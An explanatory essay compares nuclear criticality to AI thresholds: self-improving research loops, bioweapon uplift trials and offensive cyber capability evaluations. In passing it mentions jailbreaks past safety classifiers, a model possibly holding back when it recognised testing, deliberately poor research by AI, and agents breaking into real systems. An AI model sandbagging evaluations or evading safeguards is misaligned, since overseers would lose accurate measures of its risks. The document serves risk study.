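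McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind each of the 22 accidents, but several mistakes can defeat a single barrier, so their finding doesn't show that the plants met this rule. At Mayak in 1965, the wrong furnace, the missing result and the telephone mix-up all mattered, but the only barrier to an accident was the number on a card, and that number was wrong. In a narrow vessel, the same wrong number would have done no harm unless something else had also failed.

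The failures also have to be rare. In January 1963, a supervisor at another Soviet plant, the Siberian Chemical Combine, recorded a uranium content of 180 grams per kilogram as 18. An operator later telephoned the laboratory for a measurement of the resulting solution, which would normally have exposed the mistake, but the laboratory gave the figure for a different vessel, which was also ten times too low. The two errors were independent and agreed by coincidence, and the solution went critical.

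Favourable geometry can also fail if nobody checks that the vessel has kept its shape. In 1997 a plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, had an accident in two flat tanks that were designed to be 100 millimetres thick but had bulged to 132 millimetres in places. They also held uranium enriched to 90 percent, although the approval covered only 36 percent. According to calculations for the tanks as designed, the pair could not go critical with less than 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but they did with about 17. Because the tanks were considered safe by design, the plant had no means of measuring how much uranium was collecting in them.

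### Accidents small enough to learn from

The 22 accidents killed nine people. The NCSD Education Committee notes that all nine were within about a metre of the material. Serious but non-fatal exposures reached out to about five metres. In a solution, heat and gas bubbles both lower k, so the reaction usually limits itself without bursting the vessel. No accident damaged the process equipment. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was running again within three days of its accident in 1958, and the Siberian plant within twelve hours in 1963. Even at Tokaimura, none of the roughly 200 neighbours who had to leave their homes received more than 25 millisieverts (2.5 rem).

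The industry could therefore make mistakes and study them afterwards. American specialists began to publish safety guides in 1957, and plants hired people whose only job was to prevent criticality. Before the first Russian accident, nearly every Russian process vessel had an unfavourable shape, because wide vessels allow more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. This probably explains much of why accidents became about ten times rarer.

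Learning from accidents was slow and deadly. After the 1957 accident, Mayak set up experiments to measure critical sizes properly. Within two months, three of the experimenters lifted a vessel to pour out the last of a solution, and their bodies reflected enough neutrons to help set off a burst that killed them. Solvent that had collected plutonium or uranium unnoticed contributed to accidents at Los Alamos in 1958, in Siberia in 1963, at Mayak in 1968 and at Windscale in 1970.

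As of 2020, according to the NCSD Education Committee, Tokaimura was still the last reported accident anywhere. At the 1966 to 1999 rate, the chance of 21 years without an accident is only about 2.5 percent, so the rate has probably fallen again. The same formula gave a misleading result in 1953, and it doesn't show whether the plants have become safer or just handle less material. But unlike in 1953, there is also a physical reason to expect fewer accidents, which anyone can check by measuring the vessels.

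## AI systems that improve AI research: the closest counterpart to a chain reaction

AI developers increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and improve the training of the next system. If each better system speeds up work on its successor, progress can feed on itself, much as fission does in a reactor when the neutrons it releases split more atoms. The point at which this begins is the only proposed AI threshold that comes with an equation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it.

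### The growth equation

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this loop:

speed of improvement = c × A^r

A is some measure of capability, c is a constant and r is the returns exponent. If r is 0, A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of A takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in the equation A reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord takes that date as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take effect before then.

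Ord traces the exponent to a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. More researchers make faster progress, but doubling their number usually doesn't double the speed, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The number λ, which here has nothing to do with accident rates, measures how much extra labour helps and is at most 1. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out, and β measures how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, only the second effect operates, and r is 1 − β. But if AI systems do it, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so the labour effect enters the exponent too:

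r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by about 1.52. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by about 1.32. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by 15 percent, and r is 1.2.

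In this derivation, A measures how much research a given amount of computing power can do, which isn't the same as intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors smarter.

Values of r from different papers are not directly comparable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a "return to research" equal to λ/β in Ord's notation, so the example above has a return of 1.5 and an r of 1.2. The two measures are equal only at 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses r for the baseline pace of research, which has no threshold.

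### What crossing r = 1 would look like

Under Ord's equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
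| Sixth | 24.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

After five doublings, the doubling time has halved at r = 1.2 and doubled at r = 0.8. But the first two doublings take 22 months at r = 1.2 and 26 at r = 0.8, a difference that anyone measuring AI progress could easily miss. Closer to the threshold, the sixth doubling still takes about 11 months at r = 1.02 and 13 at r = 0.98. So crossing r = 1 would look gradual at first, even though the r = 1.2 curve goes to infinity in less than eight years.

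The exponent also differs from the multiplication factor k in what happens below 1. A burst of neutrons in a subcritical pile dies out, whereas AI with r below 1 keeps improving, just at a falling percentage rate. The thing that fades is the effect of an extra improvement. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, builds his model on that effect and defines a reproduction number

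R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. In Ord's equation, R equals λ/β, so both men put the threshold in the same place.

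Burtsev shows that the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1, so a developer could cross the threshold without noticing. Fast progress doesn't prove that R has passed 1, because in his basic model, adding computers and staff speeds up the work without changing R.

He also simulates several cases, using invented values for the strength of the feedback loop. Without feedback, AI reaches roughly human level after 24 years and a much higher level 72 years after that. With moderately strong feedback, R starts at 0.75, briefly rises above 1 to a peak of about 1.06, then falls back below 1 as ideas get harder to find. Feedback throughout this rise and fall shortens the first period to 13 years and the second to 12. With weak feedback, R never comes near 1, but AI still reaches the higher level 22 years sooner than without feedback. The simulations show that feedback can greatly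 speed up progress on either side of the threshold, though their dates aren't forecasts.

### Generation time

A uranium pile and an AI laboratory could exceed their thresholds by the same margin and still grow at very different speeds, because each cycle of the loop takes much longer in the laboratory. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. At k = 1.0006, a neutron count grows by 0.06 percent per generation and doubles in about 1,155 generations, or about two minutes by Yudkowsky's figures for Chicago Pile-1. If each generation took six months, as Burtsev assumes, an AI loop with the same gain per generation would take nearly 600 years to double. An AI loop can be abrupt only if it gains far more per generation than the pile did, or if its generations become very short.

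Generation time also determines whether growth could reach infinity. In the simple equation, gains compound continuously, but a developer has to build an AI system before it can help build the next one. If there is a minimum time per generation, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth may then be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date, whatever the value of r.

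Ord illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings stop getting faster after the fifth, nearly four years in, and speed then doubles every month. It never becomes infinite, but it still increases 4,096-fold every year.

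Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of improvement can take. A new chipmaking technology takes decades and a better training method takes months, while an AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But he expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

The slow steps therefore limit the speed of growth, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. Burtsev finds that even with unlimited research effort, the length of the development cycle caps how fast an improvement can amplify. At R = 1.5 and six months per cycle, its effect can double no faster than about every ten months. The counterpart of prompt criticality would occur if the quick loops could sustain themselves without waiting for new chips or long training runs. Ord's expectation about scaffolds matters most here, but it is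 a judgment, because nobody has measured how far the quick loops can go.

### What plays the part of the bricks

A pile has two variables, the material and the number of neutrons in it. The bricks and rods set k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. That number can grow enormously without changing k, at least until the pile heats up. The simple growth equation has only one variable, A, which both grows and drives its own growth. Some critics of the comparison therefore object that nothing in the equation corresponds to adding bricks. They suggest fire as a better comparison, because a fire produces the heat that keeps it burning.

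They are right if r is fixed. A system with r = 0.8 could then improve forever without getting any closer to r = 1, so nobody could reach the threshold by adding a little capability at a time, as the comparison with a pile suggests they could.

But r is unlikely to stay fixed. Ord notes that the simple formula assumes AI does all the research. When people do part of it, only part of λ counts. Economists often assume that an input matters in proportion to its share of spending. On that assumption, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 0.6 when AI does none of the work, 0.9 when AI accounts for half the research budget and 1 when it accounts for two thirds. AI's share of the research is then the missing second variable, and developers have been increasing it, as Fermi's team added layers to the pile.

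Despite this objection, the two cases still differ. More capable AI can take on more of the research, so increasing A raises r, whereas the neutrons in Fermi's pile did not add bricks to it. A developer who wanted to hold r steady would have to keep limiting what its systems do as they improve.

The loop may also extend beyond one developer. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can each be below the threshold while the group is above it. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or shared tools. The reproduction number for the pair is 1.1, but a laboratory that measured only its own loop would find 0.7. Two subcritical lumps of uranium can go critical in the same way when they are close enough together.

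### Current estimates

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, have tried to calculate how strong the loop is now. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computing power.

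They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The loop would sustain itself if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

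The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research as a whole speeds up less than engineering does because it also needs computing power.

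Changing the inputs within the range of published estimates can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With the other inputs unchanged, this would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent they estimate. That 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the recent rate may be higher. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19 percent per point, above even the original threshold.

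Other evidence suggests a weaker loop. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, in which case each unit of effort would yield less.

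Two of the paper's authors work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a July note for METR (2026) on the paper, they called its calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They said the most uncertain part was the effect of more capable AI on the pace of algorithmic progress. Frisch and Peierls were in a similar position in 1940, when they had a sound theory but had to guess one of its inputs.

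*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming result. In its model, progress in one field also helps research in others, and economic growth pays for more research. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, with the remaining values based on past trends in AI, simulated growth reaches infinity within six years. This doesn't contradict the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, because the simulation starts from a degree of automation that nobody has yet reached. The model is also continuous, of the kind Ord criticises for leaving out generation time, so the speed of growth before the infinity is more informative than the infinity itself.

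Forethought, a research organisation, has estimated the chance that AI could sustain accelerating progress through different feedback loops. It gives about 50 percent for AI's improvements to software alone, about 65 percent for improvements to chip technology, and about 80 percent for expanding chip production. These estimates are judgments based on qualitative arguments. The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also likely to be slow, since they involve designing chips and building factories. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year.

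More direct measurements have begun to appear, though none of them measures r. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1 percent gain, mostly on ideas that failed, while AI agents had made only small contributions. Meanwhile, an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Neither result establishes how much faster research is going, because the contest covers one narrow task and the chart measures only spending.

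Anthropic tests for acceleration directly, and found no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's safety tests. This is reassuring about the present speed of progress but is weaker evidence about r. At r = 1.2, the growth rate doubles only after A has grown 32-fold, and at r = 1.1 only after about a thousandfold growth. A developer could therefore be past the threshold for some time before failing such a test. A developer could also fail the test with r below 1, if a large purchase of computers doubled its pace.

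### How far the threshold can be calculated

The condition for self-sustaining growth is well understood. Ord, Burtsev, and Cunningham and colleagues write it differently, but in each version improvements in AI have to add research effort faster than research gets harder. How the condition applies to a real laboratory is much less certain, because the quantities in it are hard to measure and keep changing.

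Fermi could test his design in piles too small to go critical, but when AI researchers test new algorithms on small models, the results may not carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of early-stage training improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If improvements depend on scale in this way, researchers might also find better algorithms that they lack the computing power to use, and progress would stall until someone built more computers.

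The apparent value of r also depends on the scale used to measure A, whereas k doesn't have this problem because everyone counts neutrons the same way. Chess ratings, for example, improve in a roughly straight line, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring A as efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues do, but then a loop could accelerate without making AI much better at work that is hard to check automatically.

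Even a good measurement of r today would not give a reliable forecast. Ord shows that growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later growth depends on how r and the generation time change. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the pattern might look explosive, but even if it continued indefinitely, capability would never become infinite by a fixed date. Fermi could extend his line to zero because he knew that zero meant criticality and could keep adding layers of the same design, whereas AI developers change their methods as they go.

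Some of those changes are choices about behaviour. Developers decide how much research to delegate, how carefully to check it and how much to publish. The AI system's propensities matter too, since a system that deliberately did poor research would weaken the loop. Ord also warns that a single misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could corrupt all its successors.

The absence of a runaway so far is weak evidence of how strong the loop is, because until recently people did almost all the research. The early plants that held less than a critical mass offered similarly weak evidence. The danger also doesn't begin at r = 1. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, each year would still bring a decade of progress, and Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the same dangers.

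Better data would narrow the uncertainty. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and to run randomised trials of how much each new model helps. They found no public figures for the share of research budgets that goes to running AI systems, one of the main numbers needed to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

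## Biological-weapons assistance: a threshold nobody has located

Researchers can write down the condition under which AI research would start to sustain itself, but nobody has a comparable condition for the danger that an AI system will help someone make a biological weapon. Good advice might be useless to a person without a laboratory, or it might be all that a capable group was missing. AI developers still have to decide before each release how much protection a model needs. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have added strong safeguards to some models without claiming to know that the models need them.

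### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, matches each capability threshold with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under ASL-2, the company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and guards it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 tightens security against theft and adds classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for ASL-3 at a model that can "significantly assist" people with only basic scientific or technical training in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

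When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it did not claim that the model had this ability. Anthropic had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" the ASL-3 protections, but it "could not rule out the need" for them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model on relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried. This evidence was enough to trigger the protections because Anthropic's policy requires them unless it has determined that a model is well below the threshold.

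Anthropic also wrote that "as models approach our thresholds of concern, it takes longer to determine their status". At Chicago Pile-1, by contrast, Fermi's forecasts became more accurate as the pile neared criticality.

OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) applies this rating, although the company did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" in this way. OpenAI called the decision "a precautionary approach" and used the same wording for GPT-5. The rating triggered extra safeguards, including a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review.

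Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision as a model for other developers. As a decision about safeguards, it's hard to fault, because their burden is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. But OpenAI chose the "High" rating as a precaution, so people who cite it as proof that ChatGPT can help a novice build a weapon are reading too much into it.

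This kind of precaution resembles the narrow vessels in fissile-material plants, which protected workers even when they were wrong about the contents. But a classifier is much less dependable than the shape of a vessel. Anthropic's own testers found a few jailbreaks (ways of phrasing requests to get past the safeguards) that might have worked.

### Two thresholds, one of them reworded

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and, like the 2025 threshold, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new weapons that could be far more destructive.

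In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones it had already treated this way. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis. News reports that Claude models "reach CB-1" therefore overstate what the company has found.

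Anthropic has judged that its models do not cross CB-2, but in June 2026 it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where "uplift" means giving them help beyond what they could otherwise get.

This might have been enough to cross the threshold under Anthropic's April wording of CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes that version, which covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic conceded at the time that, taken "at face value", the wording already applied to many models, but argued that such a literal reading missed the risks the policy was about. By July, a model met CB-2 only if it could "functionally substitute"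 for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could manage without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. The new text may well describe the real danger better, but it also sets a higher threshold, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were near or past the old one. The April and July findings of "not crossed" are therefore based on different thresholds.

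Vague wording is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Every company got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

The tests give precise scores, but nobody knows which score would mean danger. On a set of virology questions that include images, experts average 22 percent. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35 percent in 2025, and Opus 5 scored 59 percent in 2026. Both passed the expert average with no visible consequence. Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 rest largely on slower work with human testers. MCNAIR reviewed the company's finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 and attributes most of it to the model's failure in those sessions to show strategic judgement, produce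 expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical guidance.

Anthropic skipped such sessions for Opus 5 because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. It also argues that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the right safeguards are in place. This is reasonable for a single release, but it gives the company less reason to keep looking for the threshold. Anthropic will need to know where the threshold is if the safeguards fail or someone releases an equally capable model without them.

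### What novices managed in a laboratory

Test scores can't show whether a beginner could use a model's advice to get results in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

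All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of those 77 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

Too few people finished to learn much from the comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the rate among internet users was only 6.6 percent. Given that rate, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent.

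They then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have more than doubled people's chances or reduced them by a quarter, though an improvement is more likely. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

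Even if the figure were exactly 1.4, it would not show where a danger threshold lies, because nobody has established how large an increase would be dangerous. The poor result for AI does not rule out a threshold either. The trial measured an average over students, whereas a catastrophe might need only one unusually able user. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so they may not have got the most out of it, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

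In other ways the trial made the work too easy. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Someone who succeeded there might still be unable to do the whole job alone.

Anterola and colleagues summarise Anthropic's own trials with newer models. These trials scored written protocols, not laboratory results. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, raised them 1.97-fold, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had chosen beforehand as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Anterola and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model recognised it was being tested and held back. In April 2026, testers of Claude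 Mythos Preview found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

### Attempts, success and harm

A 1.4-fold increase matters more if many people are trying than if almost nobody is. Anterola and colleagues therefore want to base thresholds on expected harm, the average harm per year. For each route to an attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

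The harm that AI contributes is the sum, across all routes, of this product minus the same product for a world without AI. A further multiplier reflects how a developer releases the model. It is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

An attempt succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt has four stages, with chances of 50, 10, 10 and 20 percent. Its overall chance is then 1 in 1,000. If AI advice makes the first stage certain to succeed, the overall chance rises to 2 in 1,000, and better advice on that stage can't raise it further. If AI instead triples the chance at each of the other three stages, the overall chance rises to 27 in 1,000. With ten attempts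 a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected toll would rise from 10 deaths a year to 20 in the first case and 270 in the second.

Anterola and colleagues think the present is closer to the first case. AI already gives about as much help as it can with the stages that need only information, while physical obstacles and a lack of hands-on skill still stop people at later stages. They expect these barriers to weaken as laboratory automation and specialised AI tools improve. They also point out that an attacker may have several ways past the same obstacle. If each of two independent routes works 10 percent of the time, someone who can try both has a 19 percent chance of getting past it.

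Without feedback, this arithmetic produces no sharp threshold like k = 1. But if several stages become easier together, the total risk can rise much faster than any one stage improves. A developer who sees steady gains on separate tests could miss how steeply the total risk is rising.

Anterola and colleagues used the method to propose a provisional limit for cyberattacks, which are common enough to count. For biology they found the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor", meaning a minimum standard that every company would share. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has measured the probability of getting through every stage, and the harm per success is a guess about something that has not happened. Experts can estimate each number and give a range, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.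 Fermi could use neutron counts to correct his advance calculation. Experts can't use the lack of attacks in the same way, because if hardly anyone has tried, the record contains almost no information about how often an attempt would succeed.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a limit would require. Specialists would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and many computer simulations would combine their estimates. The limit would apply if the 90th-percentile result exceeded an agreed increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling, and if the gain came at the stages that now stop people. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages. There is also no test that covers the whole process, is accepted by several companies and still leaves room for models to score higher.

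### Why a model alone has no critical mass

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify how a system might fail and put bounds on each failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't hold for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. It calls for risk models that trace how harm arises through people, institutions and technology together.

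Critical mass depends on surroundings too, but physicists can list and measure the relevant ones, and the same arrangement gives the same result everywhere. The danger from a model's biological assistance depends on which skills, equipment and materials the user lacks, how carefully suppliers screen orders, how quickly health authorities notice an outbreak, and whether vaccines are ready. A model might help a student past several obstacles but add nothing for a trained virologist, or only the virologist might be able to spot its mistakes and use the rest of its advice. The danger threshold therefore depends on the society as well as the model. An unchanged model could cross it because a supplier stopped screening orders, or fall back below it because a country improved its defences.

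The no-AI baseline is also hard to keep fixed. OpenAI defines "High" relative to the tools available in 2021. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025, which required blocking the AI summaries in search engines. As AI spreads through ordinary software, control groups that work without it will become harder to find, and measured uplift could shrink even as everyone becomes more capable of causing harm.

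## Cyberattack capability: a gradual rise with a line drawn across it

Measurements of what AI systems can do are much better for cyberattacks than for biology. Testers can build a computer network, tell a system to attack it and count the steps it completes, but they can't safely find out how far it would get in helping someone make a biological weapon. The cyberattack measurements mostly show a steep but gradual rise. OpenAI has set two thresholds along that rise, and in September 2026 it declared that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the higher one.

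### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish at all. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

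With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five if the two were equally good. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never did. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered the first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's May post reported 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result by July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

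The simulation is easier than most real targets. Nobody defends the network, and the model starts with access to it and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic test on other simulated networks, found that the leading systems complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but are not yet reliable from start to finish. AISI's operators also told the model to attack, whereas in the 2026 break-ins AI agents entered real systems on their own.

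### A trend that steepened

AISI also has a larger set of short tasks, each testing one skill. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model keeps that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

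Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are too easy to show which. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A test that a model always passes can show that the model is above some level, but not how far above. AISI also says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

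The results also depend on how many tokens (pieces of text) a model can read and write. AISI limits each attempt at a short task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, the limit is 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. So the same model could be below a threshold with one token limit and above it with a higher one.

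### Where OpenAI drew its lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) and build working exploits for them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

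When OpenAI issued this version in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cybersecurity risks, with or without safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though every new model might be High. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

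On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI had described their decisions about biology in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, went further and concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led sessions, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

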